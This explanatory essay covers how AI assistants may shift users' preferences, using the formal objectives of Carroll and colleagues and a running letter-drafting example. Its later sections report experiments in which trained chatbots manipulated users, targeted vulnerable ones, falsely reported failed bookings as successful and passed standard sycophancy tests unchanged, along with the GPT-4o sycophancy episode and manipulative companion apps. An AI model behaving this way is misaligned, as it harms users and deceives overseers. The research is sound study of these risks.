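There is a serious case for letting the later Ana judge her later life. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) sets out a person's possible lives in a grid, with a row for each self that judges and a column for each life it judges. In one of his examples, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he ends up in. Ana's grid has the same pattern. Bykvist argues that how good a life is depends only on the person's attitude to it while leading it. He argues the same in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which is about choices that shape the chooser's preferences. By that standard, Ana's delegated life gets +3 and her letter-writing life +1.

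But Bykvist makes two assumptions that remove much of the difficulty in Ana's case. He assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout a given life, which sets aside conflicts between earlier and later selves. He also assumes that all the preferences in the grid are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so his principle can't settle whether Ana came to like delegation in an acceptable way.

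Comparing +3 with +1 also requires that the two Anas use the same scale. Suppose Ana in B is less emphatic, and divide both her scores by three. She still prefers delegation as clearly as before and would make all the same choices. But taking over now totals −2 + (H − 1), or H − 3, which is always less than H, the total for leaving her alone. An assistant using real-time reward would therefore never take over, even though only the scale of her scores has changed, and nobody knows how to calibrate that scale.

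A defender of real-time reward might answer that the scores must already include how much each self minds. If Ana in A hated the prospect of years of delegation, she would have given the first takeover a score far below −2. Over ten months, only a score below −17 would prevent the takeover. Carroll and colleagues reply that this turns scoring into strategic voting. Ana in B could then raise her scores, Ana in A could lower hers again, and the adjustments would never end.

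They also construct a case in which maximising real-time reward goes against what both versions of a person prefer. In the first state, she rates being left alone 5 and the assistant's intervention 0. In the second state, which the intervention brings about, she rates them 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Yet an assistant that maximises real-time reward intervenes at every step except the last, because each intervention puts her in the second state for the next step, where she rates both options 20 points higher. Similarly, if an assistant kept Ana in a good mood by flattering her, she might rate all her months higher, including those in which it wrote letters she still wished she had written herself.

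Carroll and colleagues think that the assistant should respect the judgement on which both selves agree. Bykvist disputes something close to this. He describes someone who would prefer the first of two lives whichever one she led, even though she would be indifferent to the first while living it and would favour the second while living that. He thinks it is a mistake to let the shared preference decide which life is better for her. It is possible to agree with both, because Bykvist is asking how well a life goes, while Carroll and colleagues are asking what an assistant should do to somebody. Ana might have a better life in a permanent good mood, but it might still be wrong for her assistant to put her in one against her wishes.

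### Keeping faith with the person at the start

Initial reward avoids these comparisons by using one set of scores throughout. For Ana in A, it gives the answer her earlier self would want. But the result depends on when the developer measures her preferences. Suppose the developer measures them after her year of delegation, when she is in B. Some months later, her internet fails for a fortnight, and she writes to her aunt by hand and finds that she wants to keep doing so. An assistant using the scores it learnt in B would take over the letters again, and she would soon be content with that arrangement again.

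Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a small-scale version of the value lock-in that other writers fear for whole societies. Measuring Ana's preferences again may not help, because whenever the developer asks, Ana in B will say she wants things to stay as they are. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If its user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot first learns his preferences, it may keep encouraging patterns that he might otherwise have come to question.

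Fixing the scores at the start doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave the person's preferences unchanged. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Living as a poet would satisfy his original preferences, but it would also make him averse to poetry. An assistant that maximises his original scores will therefore motivate him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he would by then score each step at −10.

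Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage Derek at every step except the last. Once the encouragement stops, he becomes ambitious again, so when he judges at the end, he approves of all the years he disliked while living them.

Carroll and colleagues adapted their Derek example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose own story was different. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he hadn't decided that poetry mattered less and had never become a poet, so the experience couldn't have put him off. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does. If he is right, it is also hard to see why Ana's preferences from a year ago should bind her assistant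 today merely because she once had them.

Parfit treats desires differently when they rest on ideals. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those future values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Someone who expects to grow wiser is an exception, but he has in effect already changed his mind. Someone who expects his ideals to get worse should side with what he used to believe.

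So it matters what kind of want Ana had, which the scores of −2 and +3 don't show. If writing to her friends was a pastime, she may have lost interest in it as Parfit lost interest in writing poems, and no one has much reason to honor her old wish. If she believed she owed her friends her own words, Ana in A has reason to regard B as a corruption, and Ana in B, if she now finds that idea too precious, has as much reason to regard A as a mistake.

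Parfit's advice to act on present values suits a person making a decision now. An assistant could follow it by planning afresh each month with the preferences Ana has that month. In her case this has the same result as myopic reward. The assistant leaves her alone while she is in A and takes over while she is in B. If she broke her wrist and needed a month of drafts, she would be in B when it healed, and the assistant would never hand the letter-writing back to her. Personalisation may already work somewhat like this. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP to study whole populations, a personalised assistant takes whatever preferences it currently infers as its target.

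### Refusing to influence anyone

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all leave Ana to write her own letters, but they are less attractive for someone who already depends on the assistant. If Ana starts in B, an assistant using natural shifts reward takes over for one more month and then withdraws for good. Constrained real-time reward makes the assistant withdraw at once if it plans for more than one month, because inaction would have returned her to A. ParetoUD also makes it withdraw, because Ana in A would object to every further draft. Apart from the one extra month under natural shifts reward, none of them gives any weight to how she feels about losing the help.

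They would also rule out much that people want. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful because it changes how its user thinks, and under the constraint it could not change that thinking any faster or better than time alone would. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to be more flexible. In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career.

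Ana's case has no such agreement, but it would if the assistant had a third option, such as correcting letters she had drafted herself. Suppose Ana in A gives a month of this +2 and Ana in B gives it 0. Both prefer it to being left alone, so an assistant that only corrected would pass the ParetoUD test. But so would one that corrected for three months out of every four and took over in the fourth. Ana in A would score those four months 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4, the same as four months of being left alone, and Ana in B would score them +3 instead of −4. Both policies pass, even though the second takes away everything Ana in A would have gained from the corrections. Carroll and colleagues leave open how to divide such gains fairly.

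### Inaction compared with what?

All of this relies on a policy of inaction whose effects someone could work out. Carroll and colleagues assume that one exists but admit that it is hard to specify in practice. They point to the same difficulty in research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content. Researchers there have compared a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed, a different algorithm, random recommendations and no platform at all, and the answer can depend on which comparison they use.

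For Ana, inaction could mean that her son never installed the assistant, that he installed it but it stayed silent until she asked for something, or that she used a competitor's assistant instead. In the first case, she would probably have written more letters herself because she had no easy alternative. Once she depends on the drafts, silence is no longer neutral, because letters go unwritten and her friends wonder what has happened to her.

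The choice of baseline can reverse the results, so that objectives meant to protect Ana from influence preserve the influence of an earlier version of the assistant. Suppose the developer compares a new version with the old one, which drafted everything. The baseline is then A in the first month and B in every later month. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant leaves Ana to write her letters for one month and takes over from the second. Under constrained real-time reward, it takes over immediately, because leaving her alone now counts as influence. Under ParetoUD, it also takes over every month, because Ana in B would be worse off with anything else.

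Even with no assistant on her laptop, Ana may still be influenced by assistants. If most of her friends send letters drafted by one, her idea of what a letter should be will change with theirs. An experiment can supply a baseline by giving some people no assistant, but the four-week chatbot trials compared chatbots with other chatbots, and no experiment can show how Ana's own year would have gone without one. Carroll and colleagues hold that the idea of inaction is still useful for theory, and that developers should be more cautious about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. The advice is sensible, but it gives a developer no way to tell whether the assistant caused a particular change in Ana.

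### The same numbers with a different story

Even if we knew the baseline perfectly, the scores would leave something out. Suppose Tomasz, a retired teacher, can barely hold a pen any more. He has a good dictation assistant but refuses to use it. In state A, he wants to write by hand, so he gives −2 to the assistant taking over his letters and +1 to writing them himself. In state B, once he is used to dictating, he gives +3 to the help and −1 to being without it. The actions, their effects and the scores are the same as in Ana's case.

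For Tomasz, an assistant that gets him past the first month seems helpful, perhaps even kind. For Ana, the same policy seems like one a good assistant shouldn't follow, or at least not without asking her. The grid doesn't show that Tomasz regains something he had almost lost, his letters to friends, while Ana gives up something she could do perfectly well.

Carroll and colleagues make the point by reusing the numbers from their example of Bob's conspiracy theories in a different story. An AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she wants to have been nudged, and would want it the next time too. One could say that the energised Diana is her better self. They don't insist on this, because the nudge may also be paternalistic, and Diana may have every right to rest when she is tired. Tomasz, too,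 may have his own reasons for holding on to the pen.

Suppose that one general-purpose assistant serves both Ana and Tomasz, and that it ought to leave her alone and help him. Any rule based only on the scores and the transitions must treat them alike, so it will be wrong for one of them. A designer could fix this by adding the missing facts to the model, which is easy for two people. Carroll and colleagues grant that a designer can always pick a suitable objective for a simple case. They worry about assistants that meet thousands of kinds of situation, where nobody can list in advance every fact that makes influence welcome or unwelcome, or get reliable scores for each. Adding the facts also doesn't remove the disagreement. If the model recorded Ana's ability to write unaided, Ana in A and Ana in B would probably disagree about what that ability was worth.

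The argument depends on trusting the intuitions. A firm believer in real-time reward could say that the assistant should take over in both cases, and that the discomfort about Ana is just nostalgia on her behalf. The mathematics can't refute this, but it shows what such a person has to accept, including that the assistant should take over for the flattered Ana even though, in either mood, she would rather have written her own letters.

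### Attempts to restore a single standard

Putting the cognitive state into the world state doesn't settle which version of Ana to serve, though someone trained in reinforcement learning may suspect that it does. Ana then has a single reward function that depends on her frame of mind, with −2 for taking over when she is in A, for example, and +3 when she is in B. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the assistant adds up these scores as they arise, the designer has chosen real-time reward, with all its consequences, and that otherwise the choice is still open. The single function also leaves out what Ana in A thinks about a life spent in B, which is what made the case difficult.

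They also prove, more generally, that an ordinary Markov Decision Process can exactly reproduce any rule that scores a whole history of actions and cognitive states. In this construction, each state contains the full history so far, and the reward is zero until the end, when the assistant receives the score for the whole history. So a problem with changing rewards can always become one with a fixed reward, but only after somebody has decided how to score the histories.

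Another hope is that the two Anas would agree if they knew enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This approach may well work where the disagreement comes from ignorance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar assumption on a smaller scale. In its model, a person has one true reward function and gradually learns to act well by it, while an observer tries to infer it from the person's behaviour. This model describes Ana well if she never enjoyed composing sentences but took sixty years to realise it.

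Bykvist gives a reason to doubt that knowledge would always bring agreement. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still be glad of it afterwards, so he loses the desire if he learns that he wouldn't be. But someone who wants to marry because he holds marriage sacred, or who wants to be honest in old age even if he no longer cares about honesty by then, can keep that desire after learning that he will change. Ana could know every fact about her future contentment and still think that her friends should hear from her in her own words. We could define ideal preferences as those that track what is really worth wanting, which would make them agree by definition. But Bykvist points out that the preferences would then be redundant, because the answer would depend only on what is really worth wanting.

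A person's true preferences, if they exist, are also hard to find in practice. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A learning method could correct for every bias in her answers, which is impossible in general without assumptions about how her mind works. Or she could answer while fully informed, calm and impartial, a state no actual person is ever in. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on preference-learning methods, warns that an AI can be able to manipulate what it will learn even when the learning process starts from reasonable guesses and updates them on evidence. For example, an assistant could get either answer from Ana about her letters by choosing when to ask.

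Kanwal and Tran want the assistant to aim for a person's real well-being over time. They accept that this can't be observed and that any estimate will be imperfect, so they use meta-preferences to limit how the assistant may pursue it. Ana might allow her assistant to save her time but forbid it to change what she cares about in a friendship. Such limits provide some of the guidance that the unknown target can't. But Ana may have looser limits in B than in A, and the proposal doesn't settle which ones count. The DR-MDP can't state the limits directly either, because its reward functions score what the assistant does and not changes from one reward function to another, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead proposes treating the selves as a group and weighing their values, though the result would depend on the weights. *Choosing for Changing Selves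 I* illustrates this approach with the decision to become a parent.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of "optimal" will work when preferences change, and suggest aiming for "acceptable" instead. People help friends and children through large changes without any theory of which version of the person has authority, and mostly do it tolerably well. Similarly, societies hold elections even though theorists in social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, have proved that no voting rule has all the properties one would like.

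This is probably the best of the replies, because it requires less. An assistant that only corrected Ana's drafts, or took over only her letters to the council, might be acceptable to her in both states without being best for either. But friends who help each other in this way know a great deal that no score records, and they can be argued with and can lose the friendship. The assistant would still need some standard for when it had gone too far, and Ana's judgement of what is acceptable can change along with her other preferences. She would refuse if the assistant asked before taking over her first letter, but agree if it took over first and asked a month later.

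## Why training can reward influence over users

Trial and error can produce an assistant that takes over first and asks a month later, even if the developer didn't want one. Suppose an assistant learns from the ratings of thousands of people like Ana, and its behaviour varies a little at random. Some users who ask for help with one sentence get a whole letter back. Several dislike this and rate it poorly. Months later, though, many have got used to full drafts, ask for more of them and rate them highly. If the training method credits those later ratings to the early, unrequested drafts, the assistant will write more unrequested drafts.

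This process doesn't require a concept of what Ana wants. In reinforcement learning, whatever responds to a system's actions is part of its environment, and training finds policies that exploit regularities in that environment. A program learning to sail can learn to use the tides even if its programmers never mentioned them. Carroll and colleagues point out that users' preferences also change in regular ways, which training can exploit.

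### What counts as an influence incentive

Write ξ^θ = (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}) for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through, and π_noop for the inaction policy. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

and an influence incentive requires this of every policy that is best under an objective. If one of several equally good policies leaves the person's development alone, there is no incentive by this definition, though training might still settle on one of the others.

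Because side effects count as influence, "incentive" doesn't imply a motive here. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an objective that rewards an assistant only for behaving randomly has an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues had earlier asked a narrower question, whether a system could gain from controlling something, such as those preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

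### Which objective a training method resembles

Whether a real training method creates an incentive to influence users depends largely on whose judgement is used to score the assistant, and when that judgement is made. Carroll and colleagues compared different objectives and matched common training methods to them.

| Training method | Whose judgement enters the score | Nearest objective |
|---|---|---|
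| A recommender learns by reinforcement to maximise clicks | The user's, at the moment of each click | Real-time reward |
| Training from human feedback, counting each word or part of a word as a step | A rater's, after reading the whole answer | Final reward |
| Training from human feedback, counting each answer as a step | A rater's, on the next answer alone | Myopic reward |
| Developers learn a reward model once from a user, then optimise it over long simulated conversations | The user's, as they were when the developers learnt the model | Initial reward |

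Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are loose. Human-feedback training appears twice because its label depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, a flattering opening can change the rater's mood as they judge the rest, so their final state of mind determines the rating. This reading also requires raters to start each answer in the same frame of mind, and tired raters won't do that.

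The raters are often paid strangers who never use the assistant. Training then rewards influence over the raters, and this affects Ana only if a manner that wins them over also works on her. Changes in her own judgement can affect the score only if the developer trains on her ratings or behaviour, or on a simulation of someone like her.

The matches also depend on three idealised assumptions: that the record of an interaction reveals the person's cognitive state, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the situations that come up later. When these don't hold, the learned reward blends the judgements of many people in different cognitive states, and acts like a privileged reward that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues expect influence incentives to remain in that case, but to be harder to analyse. The labels are most useful for finding where training could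 reward influence, and don't predict what a particular system will do.

### When changing someone pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers cases where nothing happens by chance and there are finitely many situations and two cognitive states, A and B. The person starts in A and moves to B only if the assistant takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the person never returns to A.

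The theorem compares long-run averages:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · U_RT(h), as h → ∞

where U_RT(h) is the total real-time reward over h steps under policy π, starting in situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the change, and Π_A the set of policies that never cause the change. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, A) > ε, with the maximum over π_A in Π_A and ε > 0,

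then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. In words, if the changed person would on average give higher scores than the unchanged person ever could, an assistant that plans far enough ahead does best by changing them. The proof rests on the fact that moving someone into B takes a fixed number of steps and has a fixed cost, while the gain afterwards grows with every step. Eventually the gain exceeds the cost.

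So far, Ana has returned to A whenever the assistant left her alone. To apply the theorem, suppose instead that one month of drafts puts her in B permanently. Her long-run average is then 3 if the assistant takes over and 1 if it never does. The difference is 2, so the condition holds. The totals over H months are still 3H − 5 and H, so taking over gives the higher total when the horizon is at least three months.

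A stronger objection at the start would only lengthen the horizon needed for taking over to give a higher total score. If Ana in A scored the first takeover at −100 instead of −2, taking over would still give a higher total score with a horizon of 52 months or more.

The theorem has the same problem as other comparisons of scores between selves. If Ana in B used a scale a third as large, both averages would be 1 and the condition would fail. The theorem is also about the best policies, which training may not find.

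### Why a short horizon is no cure

Stopping assistants from planning so far ahead helps less than one might hope. Carroll and colleagues show why by separating three effects of a longer planning horizon.

When training covers a longer series of conversations with each user, more influence becomes possible. If it takes ten conversations to talk somebody out of a hobby, a system can't attempt it in training that covers only single conversations. More influence also becomes worthwhile, because there is more time for later gains in reward to make up for early losses, as in Ana's third month. But training then also takes delayed losses into account, and these can outweigh the gains from influence.

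Clickbait is an example of this last effect. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the reader is disappointed and trusts the recommendations less. A recommender that counts only the next click will show misleading headlines to any reader who still trusts it. One that plans further ahead will choose real news, because losing the reader's trust lowers its score. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

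A longer horizon could also introduce a different problem, as in Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical recommender, where it gets rid of clickbait but makes it worthwhile to build addictive habits. There also isn't always a single horizon length above or below which influence yields more reward. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, with the reward falling by one each step after that. Influence yields more total reward only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

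A system that makes one short-term decision at a time can also end up optimizing for long-term effects. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the viewer will stay on the site, and the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version. The recommender chooses only the next video, but its predictions gradually come to reflect the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real platforms change too much for the result to apply exactly, but a developer can't rule out long-term incentives just because each decision is short-sighted.

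### Systems that learnt to influence simulated users

Two years before the theorem, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender whose users' tastes could change, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near the same point. Tastes moved according to an economic model in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. The researchers also made users choose more predictably in some regions of the circle than in others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users to the more predictable regions.

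A recommender trained for long-run engagement achieved 7.49 units of it, against 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next choice. But the long-run recommender's choices scored −0.08 when measured by users' original tastes, while the short-sighted one's scored 1.99. The long-run recommender had shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region, and the short-sighted one had done the same to a smaller degree. Penalizing such shifts raised the score by original tastes to 6.21 but reduced engagement somewhat.

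The simulation implements Russell's argument about predictable users, and Russell was one of the researchers. But they chose the set-up so that a learning system would act on the incentive, and they warn that not every real setting will have that property. The result shows that training can produce this kind of influence where it is rewarded, but not how often it is rewarded with real people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Each user wanted support with a personal problem, a booking (which the chatbot's software failed to make), advice about a risky act, or a discussion of politics. In each round, they trained the chatbot on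 the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging harmful wishes, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out risks and agreeing with extreme opinions. Williams and colleagues then tested the conversations about personal problems with a more realistic mix of users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learnt to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it also learnt to target them without such labels. If this happened in practice, the people most exposed could be those who already relied on the assistant most.

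Most of these behaviours exploit wants that the simulated users already had, or hide facts from them. The advice setting is closest to Ana's case, because an undecided user could follow the chatbot's encouragement, enjoy the result and then rate its later replies more generously. Williams and colleagues admit that this arrangement is unrealistic. Their main conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. So the experiment shows that a chatbot can quickly learn people's weak spots, but not that it can slowly change their preferences, as the theorem allows.

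### Evidence from real people

Simulated users may be easier to win over than real ones. El and Zou (2025) partly tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. The approval carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

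The models often became less honest, although they were instructed to be truthful. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harm, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, so greater approval usually came with less honesty, but not always. The audience saw each message once, so the results don't show how repeated exposure would affect their preferences.

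In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained two models on ratings that about 1,500 people had given chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. They rated the two trained models 4 to 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the model the researchers had started from. The trained models also scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, on scales from 1 to 10. Replies with more of either trait got better ratings, even after the researchers controlled for reply length.

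Specific, concrete content had a larger effect on ratings than either trait, so people mostly rewarded something useful. But in the month-long British trial, relationship-seeking made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The two experiments suggest that ratings from a session of under an hour can select for a manner that later increases demand for that manner. The shift in *PRISM-X* was small, and the experiments used different models, so ordinary preference training may not move a model far enough to produce the effect seen in the month-long trial.

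### From single ratings to longer horizons

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes, including some to memory, may together have made the model more sycophantic. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, OpenAI launched it because users' evaluations were positive.

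In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The analysis of horizons suggests this could help with flattery that people tire of, because their later disappointment would count. It could also reward slow changes that leave people more satisfied. Ana, for example, would score very high on long-term satisfaction after her year.

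Even a company that trains only on single replies may select for long-term effects. OpenAI tests promising models on a small group of users and looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. If a company keeps the versions that people come back to, it is selecting for effects on users that can take weeks to appear. Better measures of what happens to users would help, but *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, points out that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into training signals.

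Researchers have developed ways to train assistants over longer interactions. In *UserRL* (2025), an assistant learns from conversations with simulated users, and one version of the method credits each turn with discounted rewards from later turns. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses whole conversations with a simulated user, but rewards the assistant for completing tasks. The assistant then has less to gain from changing what the user wants, as long as the measure of success doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

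*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a small language model to maximise the predicted satisfaction of a particular user. The predictions correlated fairly well with real ratings, at 0.70. However, they treat the user's history as fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for making someone easier to please later.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes that assistants keep learning from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement. Ana's reactions would then help train her own assistant, and her growing taste for full drafts would become part of what it is trained to satisfy. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation risks manipulation and value lock-in, but considers these risks manageable within universal safety limits. None of the experiments described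 here trained an assistant for months on one real person's approval, so they can't show how strong the incentive to influence the user would be in such a system.

### Written principles, and users who leave

Developers train on more than approval. OpenAI starts from written principles, called the Model Spec, and uses ratings to teach its models how to apply them. If the principles forbid flattery and deception, and training gives them enough weight, some policies that would score best on approval will no longer score best overall. The GPT-4o update shows that this balance can fail, but that a company can notice and reverse the failure within days or weeks.

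Williams and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, and in one version it checked them against written principles. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Principles also work best on harm that shows up in a single conversation. Ana had asked for each of her drafts, and a reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing wrong.

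People's preferences may also be harder to shift than the examples suggest. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of *PRISM-X* participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Yet when the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%. This is some reassurance, although people may be reluctant to disown their words, and the statements described how an AI should behave rather than how much to rely on one.

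Users who regret their dependence can cancel their subscriptions, so a developer that trains for long-term use also has a reason to avoid causing such dependence. That incentive is weaker when leaving is hard, and some products make it harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when users try to leave, and that these messages increase engagement. It did not establish whether the messages resulted from training, developers' instructions or something else.

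The check also depends on users regretting what the assistant did. If Ana's assistant had made her miserable, she might have cancelled, and her cancellation would have counted against the assistant's behavior. But she is glad of the help and renews every year, so a retention measure counts her as well served.

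## What real conversations show about reliance and approval

Outsiders can rarely check whether satisfied users are well served, because companies hold both the conversations and the ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had access to both for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, they estimated how often conversations risked leading users to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect their values, and examined how users had rated such conversations. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so this is largely a company's study of its own product, although the results are unflattering.

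### When relying on an assistant is disempowering

Sharma and colleagues use the term "situational disempowerment" for a condition that comes in degrees. People are more disempowered in a situation the more that:

1. they believe false things about the world;
2. their judgements of what is good or right fail to reflect what they really value;
3. what they do, or what others do on their behalf, goes against those values.

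An exchange with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. "Values" here means the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing wants.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub. It could press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic need above conservation. Or, short of time, she could submit a public comment that the assistant drafted and that doesn't express her view, even though she knows the facts and what she cares about.

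By this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver still knows where she is and can go where she likes. The loss is disempowering only if the skill was part of how she perceives the world, senses what is important to her, or acts on it. The definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can still do, so it doesn't cover how she would manage if the GPS failed.

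Deference isn't disempowering in itself either. Children defer to their parents, and patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities. A doctor could disempower patients, because doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor does what patients consider to be in their own best interest.

For Ana, the answer depends on which values count as hers. If she has learnt that composing sentences never mattered much to her, the drafts do her no harm. If she still believes that her friends should hear from her in her own words, every draft she sends is out of line with her values, however good the letter is. But if her values have changed, the answer under the definition depends on whether her old or new values are used. Sharma and colleagues describe values as something each person must discover for themselves.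 That description fits someone who is finding out what she already cares about better than someone whose values have changed.

### Grading 1.5 million conversations

Conversations seldom reveal a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features that make disempowerment more likely. They looked for three kinds, one for each part of the definition. They also looked for four "amplifying factors", one of which is reliance and dependency. They expected these factors to raise the risk of disempowerment without being disempowering themselves.

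The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded those with little at stake, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one from "none" to "severe" on all seven scales. Software grouped and summarised the results, so the researchers didn't read the conversations. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

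| Scale | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user submits to the assistant as a supreme or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |
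| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user's sense of self is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user can't function without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in acute crisis or may be in danger | 1 in 300 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Mild cases were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of potential.

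The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about healthcare and wellness. Ana's letters to her friends are closer to the relationships category than to software.

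To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A high score on the second measure is easy to get, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Errors also matter more when cases are rare. If the model wrongly graded one conversation in 10,000 as severe for action distortion, these mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it graded severe on that scale. The first filter probably missed some cases too, because in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full grading would have marked as moderate or severe on some scale. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

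### What reliance looks like in a transcript

The model graded reliance as moderate or severe in 3,850 conversations, or about 1 in 390. Nearly all involved intensive use, and many involved compulsive use. Some people asked whether to shower or eat first. Others worried about reaching their message limit, or dismissed therapy and family as unhelpful. Most had partial human support, but for about a quarter, human support had collapsed.

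Many of these people did not endorse their dependence. In one group of conversations that the model had flagged for moderate attachment, users described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, and about half called this a problem but kept doing it. In another group, people kept asking for reassurance after promising to stop.

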